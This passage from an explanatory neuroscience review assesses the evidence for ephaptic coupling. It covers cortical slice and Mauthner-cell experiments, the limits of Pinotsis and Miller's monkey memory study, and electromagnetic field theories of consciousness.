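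That claim is stronger than the original. In their title, Chiang and colleagues attribute the waves to "a mechanism consistent with ephaptic coupling". A cut that severs every axon and dendrite rules out synapses and gap junctions between the two sides, but it does not by itself rule out potassium or other substances diffusing through the fluid in the gap. A wave that crosses the gap shows that one side can trigger activity on the other, but not that it transmits meaningful information.

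Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, tried to address diffusion directly. They cut slices of ferret visual cortex from top to bottom, at right angles to the layers, and left the halves touching. Each half kept producing its own slow oscillation. By puffing a tiny amount of glutamate onto one half, they could trigger an Up state at a chosen time and look for its effects across the cut.

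The first effect was a faint electrical echo across the cut. The response measured about 530 microvolts where it started, 6.7 microvolts 1.5 millimetres away across the cut, and 3.5 microvolts at 3 millimetres. In one set of measurements at ten positions, the potential was inversely proportional to distance raised to the power 2.1, close to the inverse square expected for a dipole. The curve for a diffusing substance fitted badly. A sheet of Teflon between the halves, which blocks glutamate and potassium, did not significantly reduce the echo. The echo also did not depend on local firing, since it was a similar size in tissue treated with tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks spikes.

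The second and more important effect was that the spontaneous rhythm on the other side sped up when the experimenters triggered Up states faster, and slowed down when they triggered them more slowly. In one slice, the rhythm across the cut was 0.77 hertz when they triggered at 0.66 hertz, and 0.23 hertz when they triggered at 0.33 hertz. The two sides never locked together exactly, and the change took about 17 seconds on average. The effect was detectable in 10 of the 16 slices. Across 15 changes of frequency in those ten slices, the change on the triggered side accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in the change on the other side. That figure leaves out the six slices with no detectable effect, so it overstates how reliable the effect was.

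Rebollo and colleagues then turned one half upside down, so that its upper layers lay next to the lower layers of the other half. The echo still crossed the cut, but the rhythm no longer responded. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because a diffusing chemical would still have crossed into the rotated half, whereas a field's effect on a pyramidal cell depends on which way the cell points. The rotation is also a more direct control than the Teflon, which the team used to test the echo but not the change in rhythm.

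They tested the rhythm in only three rotated slices, and six of the 16 normal slices had also shown no effect. At that rate, all three rotated slices would show no effect about one time in twenty even if rotation made no difference. Rotation also brings different layers into contact and involves more handling of the tissue. The reversed field did not push the rhythm the other way, though one might expect it to. Reversing the coupling in the paper's computer model also left the rhythm unchanged, and Rebollo and colleagues suggest that the network amplifies a push towards threshold but not a push away from it.

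This explanation depends heavily on amplification, because the potentials recorded across the cut were small. In the 2011 experiments on single neurons, the weakest effective stimulus changed the potential outside the cell body by about 70 microvolts, ten times the echo at 1.5 millimetres. The field must have been stronger right beside the cut, and the intact synapses within each half could spread a small advance in timing from cell to cell. Still, nobody measured the membrane voltage of the cells that were supposed to respond.

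Rebollo and colleagues also compared the speed of the responses with that of potassium diffusion. After they used a drug to make the activity resemble epilepsy, responses crossed the cut at about 390 millimetres per second. Published speeds for potassium diffusion range from 0.05 to 8 millimetres per second, so the responses were at least about 50 times faster. This is good evidence that diffusion did not carry the epilepsy-like responses. Speed is less informative about the gradual change in the slow rhythm, which developed over many seconds, so the evidence against diffusion there comes mainly from the rotated slices.

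### Circuits in which a field effect has a known job

An ephaptic effect has its clearest function in a circuit that helps fish escape predators. A bony fish has two very large neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the brainstem, and a single spike in either can start a violent turn away from a predator. A dense cap of tissue surrounds the start of the cell's axon, where its spikes begin, and the fibres of certain inhibitory neurons end inside this cap. Electrical resistance there is unusually high, so when those neurons fire, some of their current flows into the Mauthner cell's axon rather than out through the fluid. This moves the axon's membrane away from the threshold for a spike.

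The voltages are much larger than those in the cortex. Faber and Pereda report that the potential in the cap can reach 20 millivolts. One inhibitory neuron contributes about 0.4 millivolts, which implies that around 50 of them fire together. The same neurons also release an inhibitory transmitter, glycine, which takes effect about half a millisecond after the electrical inhibition. The electrical effect is early enough to influence whether the cell triggers an escape from a sound, which is determined within a fraction of a millisecond.

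Experimenters have shown that the fish's circuit depends on the field. They played a sound too weak to make the Mauthner cell fire, and cancelled the field with a small current from an electrode inside the cap. The same sound then made the cell fire. The experiment resembles the one with negative feedback in ferret slices, but here the electrode sat exactly where the natural field acts, and the field was large enough to measure and neutralise. The experiment left the glycine synapses in place and came close to the ideal of removing only the field's effect from the circuit.

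The cerebellum has a similar arrangement. Inhibitory neurons called basket cells wrap their endings tightly around the start of a Purkinje cell's axon. Purkinje cells are the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. According to Faber and Pereda, Antonin Blot and Boris Barbour found in 2014 that a spike in a single basket cell can briefly reduce the firing of an active Purkinje cell through its electric field. The effect is almost immediate, as in the fish, but Blot and Barbour attributed it to current that charges the membrane rather than current that flows steadily through it.

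In a fly's antenna, two or more olfactory neurons usually share one hair and the fluid inside it. No synapses connect them there, yet a strong response in one can suppress the firing of its neighbour. *Inhibition among olfactory receptor neurons* covers this kind of interaction, and Faber and Pereda cite it among the models that make ephaptic effects plausible in orderly tissues. The hair's small volume and insulating wall serve the same function as the dense cap in the fish.

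These cases show that evolution can put endogenous electric fields to use. They are weaker support for the idea that a brain-wide field coordinates thought, because each depends on special anatomy that confines current to a very small space. Faber and Pereda even call the connections onto Mauthner and Purkinje cells synapses, since they join identified cells at a particular spot. They also find it surprising that the best examples are inhibitory, and know of no compelling case in which an identified neuron excites another this way.

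The Mauthner cell also only partly fits the definition of field-level coupling. Many units add their contributions in a shared medium and a function depends on the result, but the sum acts mainly on a different cell and not on the neurons that made it. (The Mauthner cell's own spike, which can drive the potential in the cap to minus 40 millivolts, does inhibit some of those neurons in return.)

### From slices to living brains

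The first requirement for an effect in a living brain is a strong enough field. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* collects measurements from behaving animals, which can be set beside the fields that entrained the rat neurons of *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*:

| Rhythm | Field in behaving animals | Field that entrained spikes in slices |
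|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation | 1.2 V/m | 0.7 V/m at 1 Hz |
| Theta | 2–4 V/m | about 1.5 V/m at 8 Hz |
| Gamma | 0.5 V/m | 5.6 V/m at 30 Hz |

The brain's field is strong enough in the first two rows and about ten times too weak in the third. Many researchers associate gamma rhythms, which are fast oscillations above about 30 hertz, with attention and perception. The shortfall applies to single neurons with blocked synapses, and a connected network may respond to weaker fields. In slices of rat hippocampus, an alternating field of 1 volt per metre was enough to shift a fast rhythm to the field's own frequency near 50 hertz, or to half of it, though that field is still twice as strong as the natural gamma field. The strongest fields, at 8 to 14 volts per metre, accompany sharp waves in the hippocampus and very likely affect spike timing there.

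A neuron's response to a field depends on its type as well as the field's frequency. Hunt and MacIver list entrainment that differs between cell classes, and effects in human neurons, among the experimental advances of 2022 to 2024. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations by preferential phase synchronization* found that applied fields below 0.5 volts per metre entrained cortical neurons in living ferrets, and that fast-spiking cells, most of which are inhibitory, followed the field best. Polarisation of the cell body alone would not predict this, since low-frequency fields generally polarise pyramidal cells more. A cell's own firing pattern and its place in the network evidently affect its response too, so an experiment on pyramidal cells alone, like the one in 2011, cannot predict how a mixed population will respond.

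The ferret result also shows that an intact brain remains sensitive to weak fields despite its synaptic noise. In people, however, *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* reports that currents applied through the scalp failed to entrain sleep rhythms in patients with electrodes inside the brain. The strongest field measured between the electrodes was only 0.16 volts per metre, and the paper suggests that entrainment might take ten times as much. The brain's own slow-wave field is several times stronger than the field the patients received, so the failure is not evidence against effects of that natural field. The same paper notes that in behaving rats, an applied field of 1 volt per metre changed the firing rate of hippocampal neurons but not the rhythm of the local field potential.

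Slice experiments may also underestimate the natural effect, because a slice contains only a thin strip of cortex, whereas a patch of cortex in the brain has active neighbours on all sides. Rebollo and colleagues simulated both arrangements with the field as the only link between patches. On a synchrony scale from 0 to 1, the central patch scored 0.24 in a chain, where it had two neighbours, and 0.38 in a sheet, where it had six. The outer patches in both simulations received a shared rhythmic stimulus, so the scores show how well the field could pass on existing synchrony.

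But slices also exaggerate the importance of the field whenever an experimenter cuts or blocks the synapses. A very weak field may be enough to draw two halves of a slice towards the same rhythm if nothing else links them. In an intact cortex, thousands of axons join the same two regions, and the field might add too little to their effect to be detected. None of the slice experiments measures how much the field contributes when synapses are also active. The same limit applies to other isolated preparations, including printed circuits of human neurons.

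The slice experiments indicate that during slow, highly synchronised activity, such as deep sleep, the cortex's own field is probably strong enough to bias the timing of spikes and may help to keep neighbouring regions in step. The evidence that cortical tissue is sensitive to fields is strong, because applied fields have had similar effects in several laboratories and in more than one species. The evidence that the endogenous field has these effects is weaker and depends heavily on a few slices. The case is weaker still for the waking brain. When Rebollo and colleagues made the neurons in their model fire out of step, as neurons mostly do in an awake animal, ephaptic coupling affected only about 1 per cent of the firing rate. Testing whether fields nevertheless contribute to waking thought would require recordings from animals performing a task, such as monkeys.

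## Whether fields coordinate activity across brain regions

In the mid-twentieth century, researchers first tried to disturb the electric field in the brains of behaving animals to test a theory from Gestalt psychology, a school that studied how people see whole shapes and not just collections of parts. Wolfgang Köhler and others in the school proposed that seeing a shape produces a pattern of electric current in the visual cortex that corresponds to the shape. If they were right, rerouting the current should distort what the animal saw.

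### Metal and mica in the cortex

In 1951, Karl Lashley, K. L. Chow and Josephine Semmes reported putting strips of gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. Gold conducts far better than brain tissue, so they expected it to short-circuit the currents that the theory required. The monkeys' vision was not disrupted, according to Hunt and MacIver, and Lashley and his colleagues concluded that such currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

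In the 1940s Roger Sperry, who had worked under Lashley, made vertical cuts through the part of the cortex that controls the arm. The cuts severed the sideways connections within the grey matter but spared the fibres below. The animals' coordination hardly suffered, and Sperry concluded that parts of the cortex work together almost entirely through axons in the white matter underneath. In 1955 he and his colleagues sliced the visual cortex of cats and embedded tantalum wires in it. In a companion experiment they inserted plates of mica, an electrical insulator. The cats' pattern vision survived well enough that Sperry took the results as evidence against the Gestalt theory.

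Berlucchi and Marzi (2024) write in *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* that Lashley found the theory acceptable in principle, while Sperry did not. Lashley even thought that neighbouring neurons interact more outside their synapses than through them.

### MacIver's reply

The anaesthesia researcher Bruce MacIver thinks that neuroscientists misread these experiments. In *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions* (2022), he argues that the skull resists current, so the brain's currents extend further inwards than outwards. He proposes that inward currents from all over the cortex overlap near the centre of the brain and produce a much stronger field there. On this account, metal on the brain's surface disturbs only the weak outward part of the field and leaves the important inner part intact.

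The physics does not support this. A current source drives current through the whole volume rather than making separate inward and outward fields. A conductor placed anywhere changes the whole pattern, though the effect weakens with distance. Hunt and MacIver themselves now write that these fields are not directional in that sense, and argue instead that the field survived Lashley's gold because it permeates all the tissue.

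The field also does not grow stronger towards the centre. Suppose five square centimetres of cortex are active in step, with a dipole strength of 0.5 nanoampere-metres per square millimetre, which is within the measured range. The dipole formula gives a field of about 0.001 volts per metre at a distance of five centimetres. Confining the current inside the skull changes that figure only by a small factor. Adding more sources all around the brain does not strengthen the field much, because their fields point in different directions at the centre and largely cancel. MacIver cites recordings in which deep electrodes pick up signals at least as large as those at the surface, but in one of his two examples the brainstem itself generates the signals, in response to sound.

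A better reason to doubt that the gold disrupted the field much is that a conductor in tissue affects mainly its immediate surroundings. Around a metal sphere in a uniform field, the disturbance falls with the cube of the distance, and five radii from the centre it is below 2 per cent of the original field. Foil lying flat on the cortex evens out the potential along the surface, but the field of the pyramidal cells runs mostly at right angles to the surface, so the foil barely changes it. A pin pushed in at right angles to the surface would change that field more, but only nearby.

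Gold is also a poor short circuit at the frequencies of brain rhythms. Ions cannot enter the metal, so at such small voltages current crosses the boundary mainly by charging it like a capacitor. A smooth metal surface typically has a capacitance of about 20 microfarads per square centimetre. At 10 hertz, one square centimetre has an impedance of about 800 ohms, more than twenty times the resistance of a millimetre of grey matter with the same area. The gold would therefore have acted more like an insulator for slow currents. Tantalum, which grows an insulating oxide, would have conducted them even less well. Insulators do distort a field, because current has to go around them, but again mostly close by.

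The early experiments are therefore good evidence against Köhler's theory that vision depends on an undistorted pattern of current across the visual cortex, but weak evidence about ephaptic coupling as researchers now understand it. This is because most of the neurons kept their normal field, and a test of whether an animal can tell two patterns apart would probably miss a shift of a millisecond or two in spike timing. Hunt and MacIver are right that the 1951 result did not rule out ephaptic coupling, though MacIver's inward fields are not the reason.

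### How far the field reaches

A field can directly coordinate different parts of the brain only if it is strong enough when it reaches them. Ruffini and colleagues, several of whom work for the brain-stimulation company Neuroelectrics, estimated the field's strength with a detailed model of one human head. They built the model from an MRI scan and gave the scalp, skull, fluid, grey matter and white matter their own conductivities. They placed 133 dipoles, all active together, over 5.3 square centimetres of one wall of a fold in the cortex. The patch produced 16 to 32 microvolts at the scalp, a plausible size for an EEG signal, which suggests that the sources were about the right strength.

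They took 0.1 volts per metre as the weakest field likely to matter. This is a generous threshold, since by the usual conversion such a field shifts a pyramidal cell's membrane voltage by only 0.01 to 0.02 millivolts. Even so, a field this strong reached the facing wall only where the gap was narrow, at about 1.4 millimetres in the realistic head and 1 millimetre in a simplified model. It also required the stronger of their two source settings, 1 nanoampere-metre per square millimetre, which is above the measured range. In human brains these gaps are typically 0.5 to 5 millimetres wide, so many folds would be too wide.

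The field of a single dipole weakened roughly with the cube of distance, as theory predicts, and the field of the whole patch weakened roughly with the square. Ruffini and colleagues conclude that ephaptic interactions are limited to short distances, either along the same wall of a fold or directly across it. Cells on the facing wall point the opposite way, so the field would push them in the opposite phase.

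Hunt and MacIver describe the study by Ruffini and colleagues as using realistic head models from 401 people, but the full calculation covered only one head. For the 401 MRI scans, Ruffini and colleagues computed a simplified index from the shape of the cortex, which counted surfaces that face each other within 5 millimetres. The index declined with age, and age accounted for 34 per cent of its variation, or 7 per cent after they corrected for the uneven spacing of points on the digital surface. The index doesn't include any measurement of brain activity, so it cannot show that ephaptic coupling declines with age.

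By the same reasoning, a field can have only a limited effect between two areas that are not immediate neighbours. If one square centimetre of cortex is active in synchrony, again at 0.5 nanoampere-metres per square millimetre, its field one centimetre to the side is roughly 0.01 volts per metre. That would shift a membrane by one or two thousandths of a millivolt. Axons carry a far stronger signal over the same distance in milliseconds. If fields help to coordinate distant areas, they most likely do so by organising activity within each area, while axons carry the signals between them.

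### A memory task in monkeys

*In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (Pinotsis and Miller, 2023) contains the boldest claim for fields in a waking brain. Pinotsis and Miller propose that electric fields help link the groups of neurons in different areas that jointly hold a memory.

Pinotsis and Miller reanalysed recordings from two macaque monkeys. In each trial, a target appeared at one of six angles around the centre of the monkey's view and then disappeared. The monkey had to remember the target's position for 750 milliseconds, then make a saccade, a quick eye movement, there for a reward of water. Grids of 32 electrodes, each two millimetres square, recorded local field potentials in two areas of the frontal cortex that help to control eye movements, the frontal eye field and the supplementary eye field. Pinotsis and Miller analysed the signals from the 750-millisecond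 delay.

Pinotsis and Miller calculated the electric field in this study instead of measuring it. They first fitted a model of neural activity to the recorded potentials. The model treated the electrodes as a line rather than a grid, and estimated how strongly activity at each position influenced the others. It accounted for a little over 40 per cent of the variance in the data. They then put the membrane voltages from this model into a second model, which represents the parallel dendrites of many neurons as a single cylinder surrounded by conducting fluid. This gave them the potential outside the cells, and they calculated the field from its slope. The second model assumes that the cells are uniform and synchronised, so Pinotsis and Miller regard its fields as upper limits.

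In 2022 they had applied this method to the frontal eye field alone. Their estimates of the electric field varied less between trials than their estimates of neural activity, and a computer could identify the remembered angle more accurately from the field. The field "carries" the memory in the sense that someone who knew the estimated field could work out where the monkey was about to look. This doesn't mean the field stores the memory apart from the neurons, since the field disappears as soon as their currents stop.

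We would expect the field to be more stable than the activity of individual neurons even if it had no effect on them. Different neurons may take part each time an animal remembers the same thing, which neuroscientists call representational drift. The field sums the activity of many neurons, so it changes less than its parts, just as a city's electricity use is steadier than that of any one house. The greater accuracy does not require the field to affect neurons either. Pinotsis and Miller calculated the field from their estimates of activity, so it cannot contain information that those estimates lacked. The calculation can only remove noise or make the information easier to read.

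### Does the field drive the neurons?

The 2023 study also tried to establish the direction of influence. Pinotsis and Miller first compared versions of the activity model with and without feedback from the potential outside the cells to the neurons. The version with feedback explained the data better at four of the six angles in the frontal eye field and at two in the supplementary eye field.

They attribute the failures to overfitting. The version with feedback did better than the simpler model where it predicted modest ephaptic effects, and worse where it predicted that the field would change the size of activity fluctuations by as much as 200 per cent in one area and 600 per cent in the other. They may be right about overfitting, but effects so large suggest that the model represents the coupling poorly. Where the version with feedback did better, its extra term could have captured some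 other influence missing from the simpler model.

Their main evidence comes from Granger causality, a statistical method from economics. It normally tests whether the past of one quantity improves predictions of another beyond what the second quantity's own past provides. Pinotsis and Miller argued that this would not work for fields, which act almost instantly, so they replaced time with space. They took the estimated field and activity at one moment and moved along the line of electrodes from one end. At each step they tested whether the field at the positions already passed helped to predict the activity at the next.

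The influence from field to activity was stronger than the reverse at every moment and for every angle. In the paper's examples, its strength was between about 6.4 and 8.2, while the influence from activity to field never exceeded 0.08. The MIT News article *Brain networks encoding memory come together via electric fields, study finds* reported that the analysis "unambiguously" showed the fields driving the neurons.

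But this asymmetry could arise without any ephaptic coupling. The calculated field at each position is a weighted sum of the activity on both sides of it. If the field at electrode 5 depends on the activity at electrodes 3 to 7, it already includes some of the activity at electrode 6, so it helps to predict that activity even if fields have no effect on neurons. Activity would add little to predictions of the field, because a smooth field is already easy to predict from its own neighbouring values.

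Pinotsis and Miller also estimated activity using the version of the model without feedback, so as not to assume what they were trying to prove. The only causal step certain to be present in their calculation therefore runs from activity to field, yet they reported influence from field to activity. Real ephaptic effects could still have entered through the recorded data to which they fitted the model. To check, one could simulate activity without ephaptic coupling, calculate its field and run the same test. If the field still appeared to drive the activity, their result would not be evidence that fields drive activity in the brain.

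Pinotsis and Miller compare their method to using gravity readings to find minerals underground. The comparison illustrates the difficulty of inferring causation from prediction, since gravity readings can predict where ore is but don't cause it to be there.

Pinotsis and Miller also offer a theoretical argument based on synergetics, a theory of how large systems organise themselves. In synergetics, slowly changing quantities control fast ones, as the temperature of water controls the behaviour of its molecules. They suggest that the field is the slow quantity, partly because they take "quasi-static", the physicists' term for it, to mean that it relaxes slowly. But a quasi-static field changes as fast as the currents that produce it. Their other reason is that the field is stable across trials, but that doesn't mean it changes slowly within a trial. They acknowledge that the theory only motivates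 their hypothesis and cannot replace a test of it.

### One memory in two areas

Pinotsis and Miller next looked for links between the two areas. They found brief periods during the delay when the estimated field in one area helped predict the field in the other, and these were more frequent than the corresponding periods for neural activity. They also compared how the two areas distinguished the six angles. For each area, they tabulated how much the signals differed between every pair of angles, then tested whether the two tables had a similar structure. The similarity was statistically significant for the estimated fields, but not for estimated activity or for the local field potentials recorded by the electrodes.

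They conclude that electric fields could mediate the transfer of memories between the areas, and compare the field to the conductor of an orchestra. However, their method calculates a separate field for each area, rather than the single shared field the comparison suggests, and they describe these as near fields, very close to the tissue that produces them. Their mathematical model also includes ordinary connections from one area to the other. Signals along those connections could give the areas similar patterns of activity, and therefore similar fields, even if the fields had no effect on that activity.

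The comparison of tables is also weak evidence for such a large conclusion, because six angles give only 15 pairs. It is odd that the similarity is missing from the recorded potentials, since both the activity and the field were estimated from them. The modelling may have removed noise that hid a real similarity, but it could also have introduced a false one.

The study's greatest weakness is that no experiment changed the field. Pinotsis and Miller say such tests are hard in a living brain, where electrodes are far from the neurons of interest and many groups of neurons are active together, so they used several computational methods instead. They acknowledge that changes in synapses or slow waves of synaptic input could also contribute to the slow dynamics they attribute to the field, and in closing they claim only "some evidence" for their hypothesis. Hunt and MacIver are less cautious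 and cite the study as demonstrating that ephaptic coupling has a causal role in forming memory networks. As it stands, the study shows that an estimated field can conveniently summarize what a group of neurons is doing.

### Cytoelectric coupling

Pinotsis and Miller have also suggested that electric fields influence proteins and other structures inside and around neurons, and so tune the brain to process information efficiently. They call this hypothesis cytoelectric coupling. Fields seem unlikely to act directly on single molecules. A field of one volt per metre produces a voltage difference of about 10 nanovolts across a protein 10 nanometres wide, whereas a protein in the membrane already sits in a field of around ten million volts per metre. An indirect effect is more plausible. If a field changes when neurons fire, it could affect which synapses become stronger, since that depends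 partly on spike timing, and stronger synapses involve changes in proteins. The hypothesis therefore depends on the same unproven step as the memory study, that the brain's own field changes spike timing enough to matter.

### The heartbeat objection

Many neuroscientists regard the field as a by-product, and Christof Koch, György Buzsáki and Costas Anastassiou compared it to the sound of a heartbeat. Koch doesn't dismiss ephaptic coupling, though, and he helped run the 2011 experiments on single neurons in slices. The comparison shows how little a correlation can prove. The sound of a heart changes with exercise, reveals a faulty valve and would predict the next beat very well, even though it is a by-product of the beating. Similarly, synaptic currents always produce a field, so the field will carry some trace of whatever those currents represent.

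Miller answers that many cortical neurons spend much of their time close to firing, when weak fields affect them most. "It's hard to imagine evolution not exploiting that," he told MIT News. The fish's Mauthner cell shows that evolution has sometimes exploited electric fields. But a neuron close to firing is just as sensitive to its synapses, and a single synapse can shift its voltage by as much as a typical brain field does. Evolution would have to make use of the field despite thousands of such inputs, and nobody has shown that it does so in the cortex.

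Experiments with applied fields partly answer the objection. Ruffini and colleagues cite 2019 work in which weak currents through the scalp entrained single neurons in monkeys, so neurons in an intact primate brain respond to weak applied fields. To show that the brain's own field matters, an experimenter would have to cancel or alter it during a task, as physiologists did in the fish.

The memory task would suit such an experiment. If the field guides the neurons, imposing the pattern for 60 degrees while a monkey remembers 120 degrees should pull its eye movements towards 60, while a scrambled pattern of the same strength should not. Currents through the scalp are too diffuse to impose these patterns, because the fields they make vary over centimetres and the patterns vary within two millimetres. The experimenter would need many small electrodes in or on the cortex, and would have to keep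 the currents too weak to make neurons fire directly.

A simpler test would compare cells that point in opposite directions. A field that raises the voltage of one cell body should lower that of the other, so their spikes should shift in opposite directions. Synaptic input shared by the two cells would normally shift both the same way. Finding opposite shifts in an awake animal, in step with the animal's own field, would be much stronger evidence than any prediction of one modelled signal from another.

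## Theories that place consciousness in the electromagnetic field

Field theories of consciousness claim that the brain's electromagnetic field, or some pattern in it, is experience itself. Even if an experiment showed that the brain's own field shifts spikes in an awake animal, this would show only that the field has a function; blood flow also has a function in the brain, and nobody thinks that it is conscious. Köhler's theory of currents in the visual cortex was a forerunner of these theories, and the modern versions date from about 2000.

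Most of this literature comes from the theories' supporters. Seven people edited the collection *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (2024), including those who proposed three of the four theories below, and the editors wrote or co-wrote six of its fourteen articles. Supporters sometimes summarize experiments inaccurately. For example, Pinotsis and Miller calculated the brain's electric fields from recordings made inside monkeys' brains, but McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, writes that they found stable memories in these fields "as detected by EEG".

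### Four versions of the idea

The biologist Johnjoe McFadden calls his version conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory. In *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, McFadden (2020) argues that nothing physical in a computer holds combined information at any single moment. A logic gate turns two inputs into one output, but the output comes later, when the inputs may already have changed for the next calculation. McFadden thinks neurons have the same limitation. A neuron that responds to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston has only a firing rate, which cannot contain her face. A field, by contrast, combines contributions from many sources at every point at once. He concludes that experience is the information in the brain's field, as it feels from the inside.

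In CEMI theory, the field also affects behavior. Neurons that fire in synchrony load their information into the field, the combined field influences other neurons that are close to threshold, and those neurons drive speech and movement. McFadden thinks people experience this loop as free will. He suggests that evolution made some circuits sensitive to the field, which became the conscious mind, and made others insensitive to it. In his account, a beginner at the piano needs the field's small influence to hit the right notes. Practice strengthens the synapses involved until the pianist no longer needs the field and conscious attention only interferes with playing.

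The neuroscientist Susan Pockett gives the field a smaller role. In *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (2017), she argues that all neural processing is unconscious, but that some of it briefly creates three-dimensional patterns in the local field potential, and that these patterns are sensory experiences. Her main evidence is about timing. Signals from the senses reach the primary sensory cortex within about 20 milliseconds, mainly at star-shaped cells whose currents largely cancel outside the cell. At about 80 to 100 milliseconds, feedback from other areas reaches the aligned dendrites of pyramidal cells and produces a much larger field. A magnetic pulse that disrupts the area at this second stage can abolish the experience. However, the pulse disrupts both the feedback and the field, so these experiments cannot show which of the two matters.

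Pockett accepts that such patterns fade within a few millimetres and so cannot act directly on the distant neurons that start a movement. She concludes that consciousness does not start movements. But she holds that the field must act on the neurons that produce it, since otherwise nobody could report an experience. *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* therefore goes too far when it describes experience in her theory as an epiphenomenon, a by-product without effects.

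Colin Hales, a neuroscientist at the University of Melbourne, uses "field" in a much broader sense. Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, point out that atoms, membranes and chemical reactions are all electromagnetic. On this view, a neuron is made of fields as well as producing one. Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, argue that scientists who look for the neural correlates of consciousness are already describing the behaviour of fields under other names. The fields Hales describes begin at the membrane, where they are millions of times stronger than those between cells, so his position depends less on ephaptic coupling than McFadden's.

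The brain is made of electromagnetic fields, but so are a pancreas, a rock and a digital computer. Kitchener and Hales admit that physics does not yet specify which arrangement of fields produces experience, and they present their paper as an argument for seeking consciousness in these fields, not as a finished theory.

The philosopher Tam Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least a trace of mind. In *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (2019), they reason that everything oscillates and that things oscillating close together often fall into a shared rhythm, or resonance. They propose that this resonance joins tiny minds into a larger one, often because information starts to pass between them much faster. In *Fields or firings?*, Hunt and Jones propose that this process occurs mainly in electromagnetic fields and that the smaller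 minds survive inside the larger one. Hunt and Schooler have to explain why a brain is so much more conscious than its parts, whereas McFadden and Pockett have to explain why some fields are conscious at all.

### The argument from unity

All four theories appeal to the binding problem, which is how a brain that handles colour, shape and sound in different places gives rise to one experience. The argument goes roughly like this:

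1. A person experiences colours, sounds and thoughts together, as parts of one scene.
2. The brain processes them separately, and no physical state of the neurons holds them all together at one moment.
3. The brain's field is a single thing that combines the contributions of all its active neurons.
4. The field is therefore a better candidate for experience than the neurons are.

In support of the second premise, Hunt and Jones note that the visual circuits for colour and for shape have few if any synapses between them and do not converge on any central visual area. They suggest that the fields of the two circuits could still meet where the circuits lie close together.

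The third premise is true only in a weak sense. In *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, McFadden compares the brain's field to Wi-Fi, which lets someone download a whole film anywhere within range of the router. A router broadcasts the film piece by piece in radio waves, and the brain emits practically none. At any given moment, the electric field at a point in the brain has a single strength and direction, due mostly to cells within a millimetre or so. Nobody could work out from these what millions of separate neurons were doing. McFadden estimates that one neuron's field extends about 80 micrometres and reaches at most 200 other neurons. If neurons on one side of the brain carry information about a colour and neurons on the other side carry information about a sound, the two are nearly as separate in the field as in the neurons.

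The difficulty is clearer in split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut their corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain, and in some tests each half seems unaware of what the other has seen, even though the skull still contains one continuous field. McFadden replies that fields weaken quickly with distance, so chains of synchronised neurons have to relay conscious information between the halves, and the surgery breaks these chains. This reply fits the physics, but it relies on axons and synapses to unify the two halves, which they cannot do according to the second premise.

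Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, takes the opposite view of these patients. He cites evidence that each patient still behaves as one conscious agent, and suggests that slow field rhythms cross the gap while fast ones cannot. But in a quasi-static field, slow and fast rhythms fade with distance in almost the same way. Slow rhythms reach farther only because more neurons take part in them. Field theorists can explain both one mind and two in these patients, which suggests that the theory does not yet predict either.

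The argument also assumes that a unified experience needs a unified physical basis, but a description of a round table does not have to be round. A functionalist can say that colours and sounds belong to one experience because the person can report, remember and act on them together, and neurons can coordinate this over a few tenths of a second. Field theorists object that this explains unified behaviour but not how unity feels. They may be right, but the field doesn't explain that either. A field has different values in different places, and smooth variation between them is no reason for them to belong to the same experience.

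### The argument from synchrony

McFadden bases another argument on perception experiments from David Leopold's laboratory, in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot vanished from view. In the early visual areas V1 and V2, rhythms of about 9 to 30 hertz in the local field potential tracked what the monkeys saw, but the firing of neurons did not. Synchronous activity makes strong fields. McFadden sees no obvious reason why synchrony should matter to neurons that communicate only through synapses, so he concludes that it matters because of the field.

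But synchrony affects whether a neuron fires even without any field effect. Inputs that arrive together add up on the membrane before the charge leaks away, so they are more likely to make the cell fire than the same inputs spread over a longer time. McFadden replies that unconscious processing should need coincident inputs just as much. He may be right, but then synchrony would be only part of what makes processing conscious, and it would not follow that the rest is the field. The monkey experiment has the same limitation. The local field potential comes largely from synaptic currents, so if perception tracks the potential, it also tracks synaptic activity.

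Some of the brain's largest and most synchronised fields occur when consciousness is absent. Deep sleep produces large slow waves, and epileptic seizures and anaesthesia can also involve strong synchrony. Hunt and Jones use seizures and anaesthesia as evidence that synchronous firing does not bind experience together, and propose that synchronous fields bind it instead. But synchronous firing in aligned cells makes the fields strong and synchronous, so the same cases also count against their proposal.

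McFadden replies that a seizure's field is strong but carries almost no information about the world. Pockett argues that a conscious field needs both sufficient strength and a particular pattern. From recordings on the surface of the brain, she and her colleagues estimated a minimum power of about 50 microvolts squared per hertz, over frequencies from 1 to 100 hertz. For the pattern, she predicted a layer of negative potential near the surface of the sensory cortex with two positive layers below. But recordings from the auditory cortex of awake monkeys showed the negative potential reaching much deeper, with a single positive region at the bottom. She regards her prediction as partly right. These replies are reasonable, but they shift the explanation from the field's strength to its information or structure, and neurons have information and structure too.

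Pockett has proposed an experiment to separate the two, using epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The experimenter would play a click and inject just enough current to cancel the potential that the click normally evokes, then ask whether the patient heard it. By 2017 Pockett had tried for five years to find somewhere to do this.

If the patient still heard the click, that would be strong evidence against Pockett's theory, provided that the current had cancelled the pattern throughout the tissue and not just at the electrode. If the patient heard nothing, the result would be harder to interpret. Changing the potential outside a neuron changes its membrane voltage, so the click might disappear because the neurons behaved differently. Pockett would check that the injected current was the exact inverse of the missing potential. She thinks this would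 show that the synapses were working normally, but it would not show that the cells fired normally.

### One thought at a time

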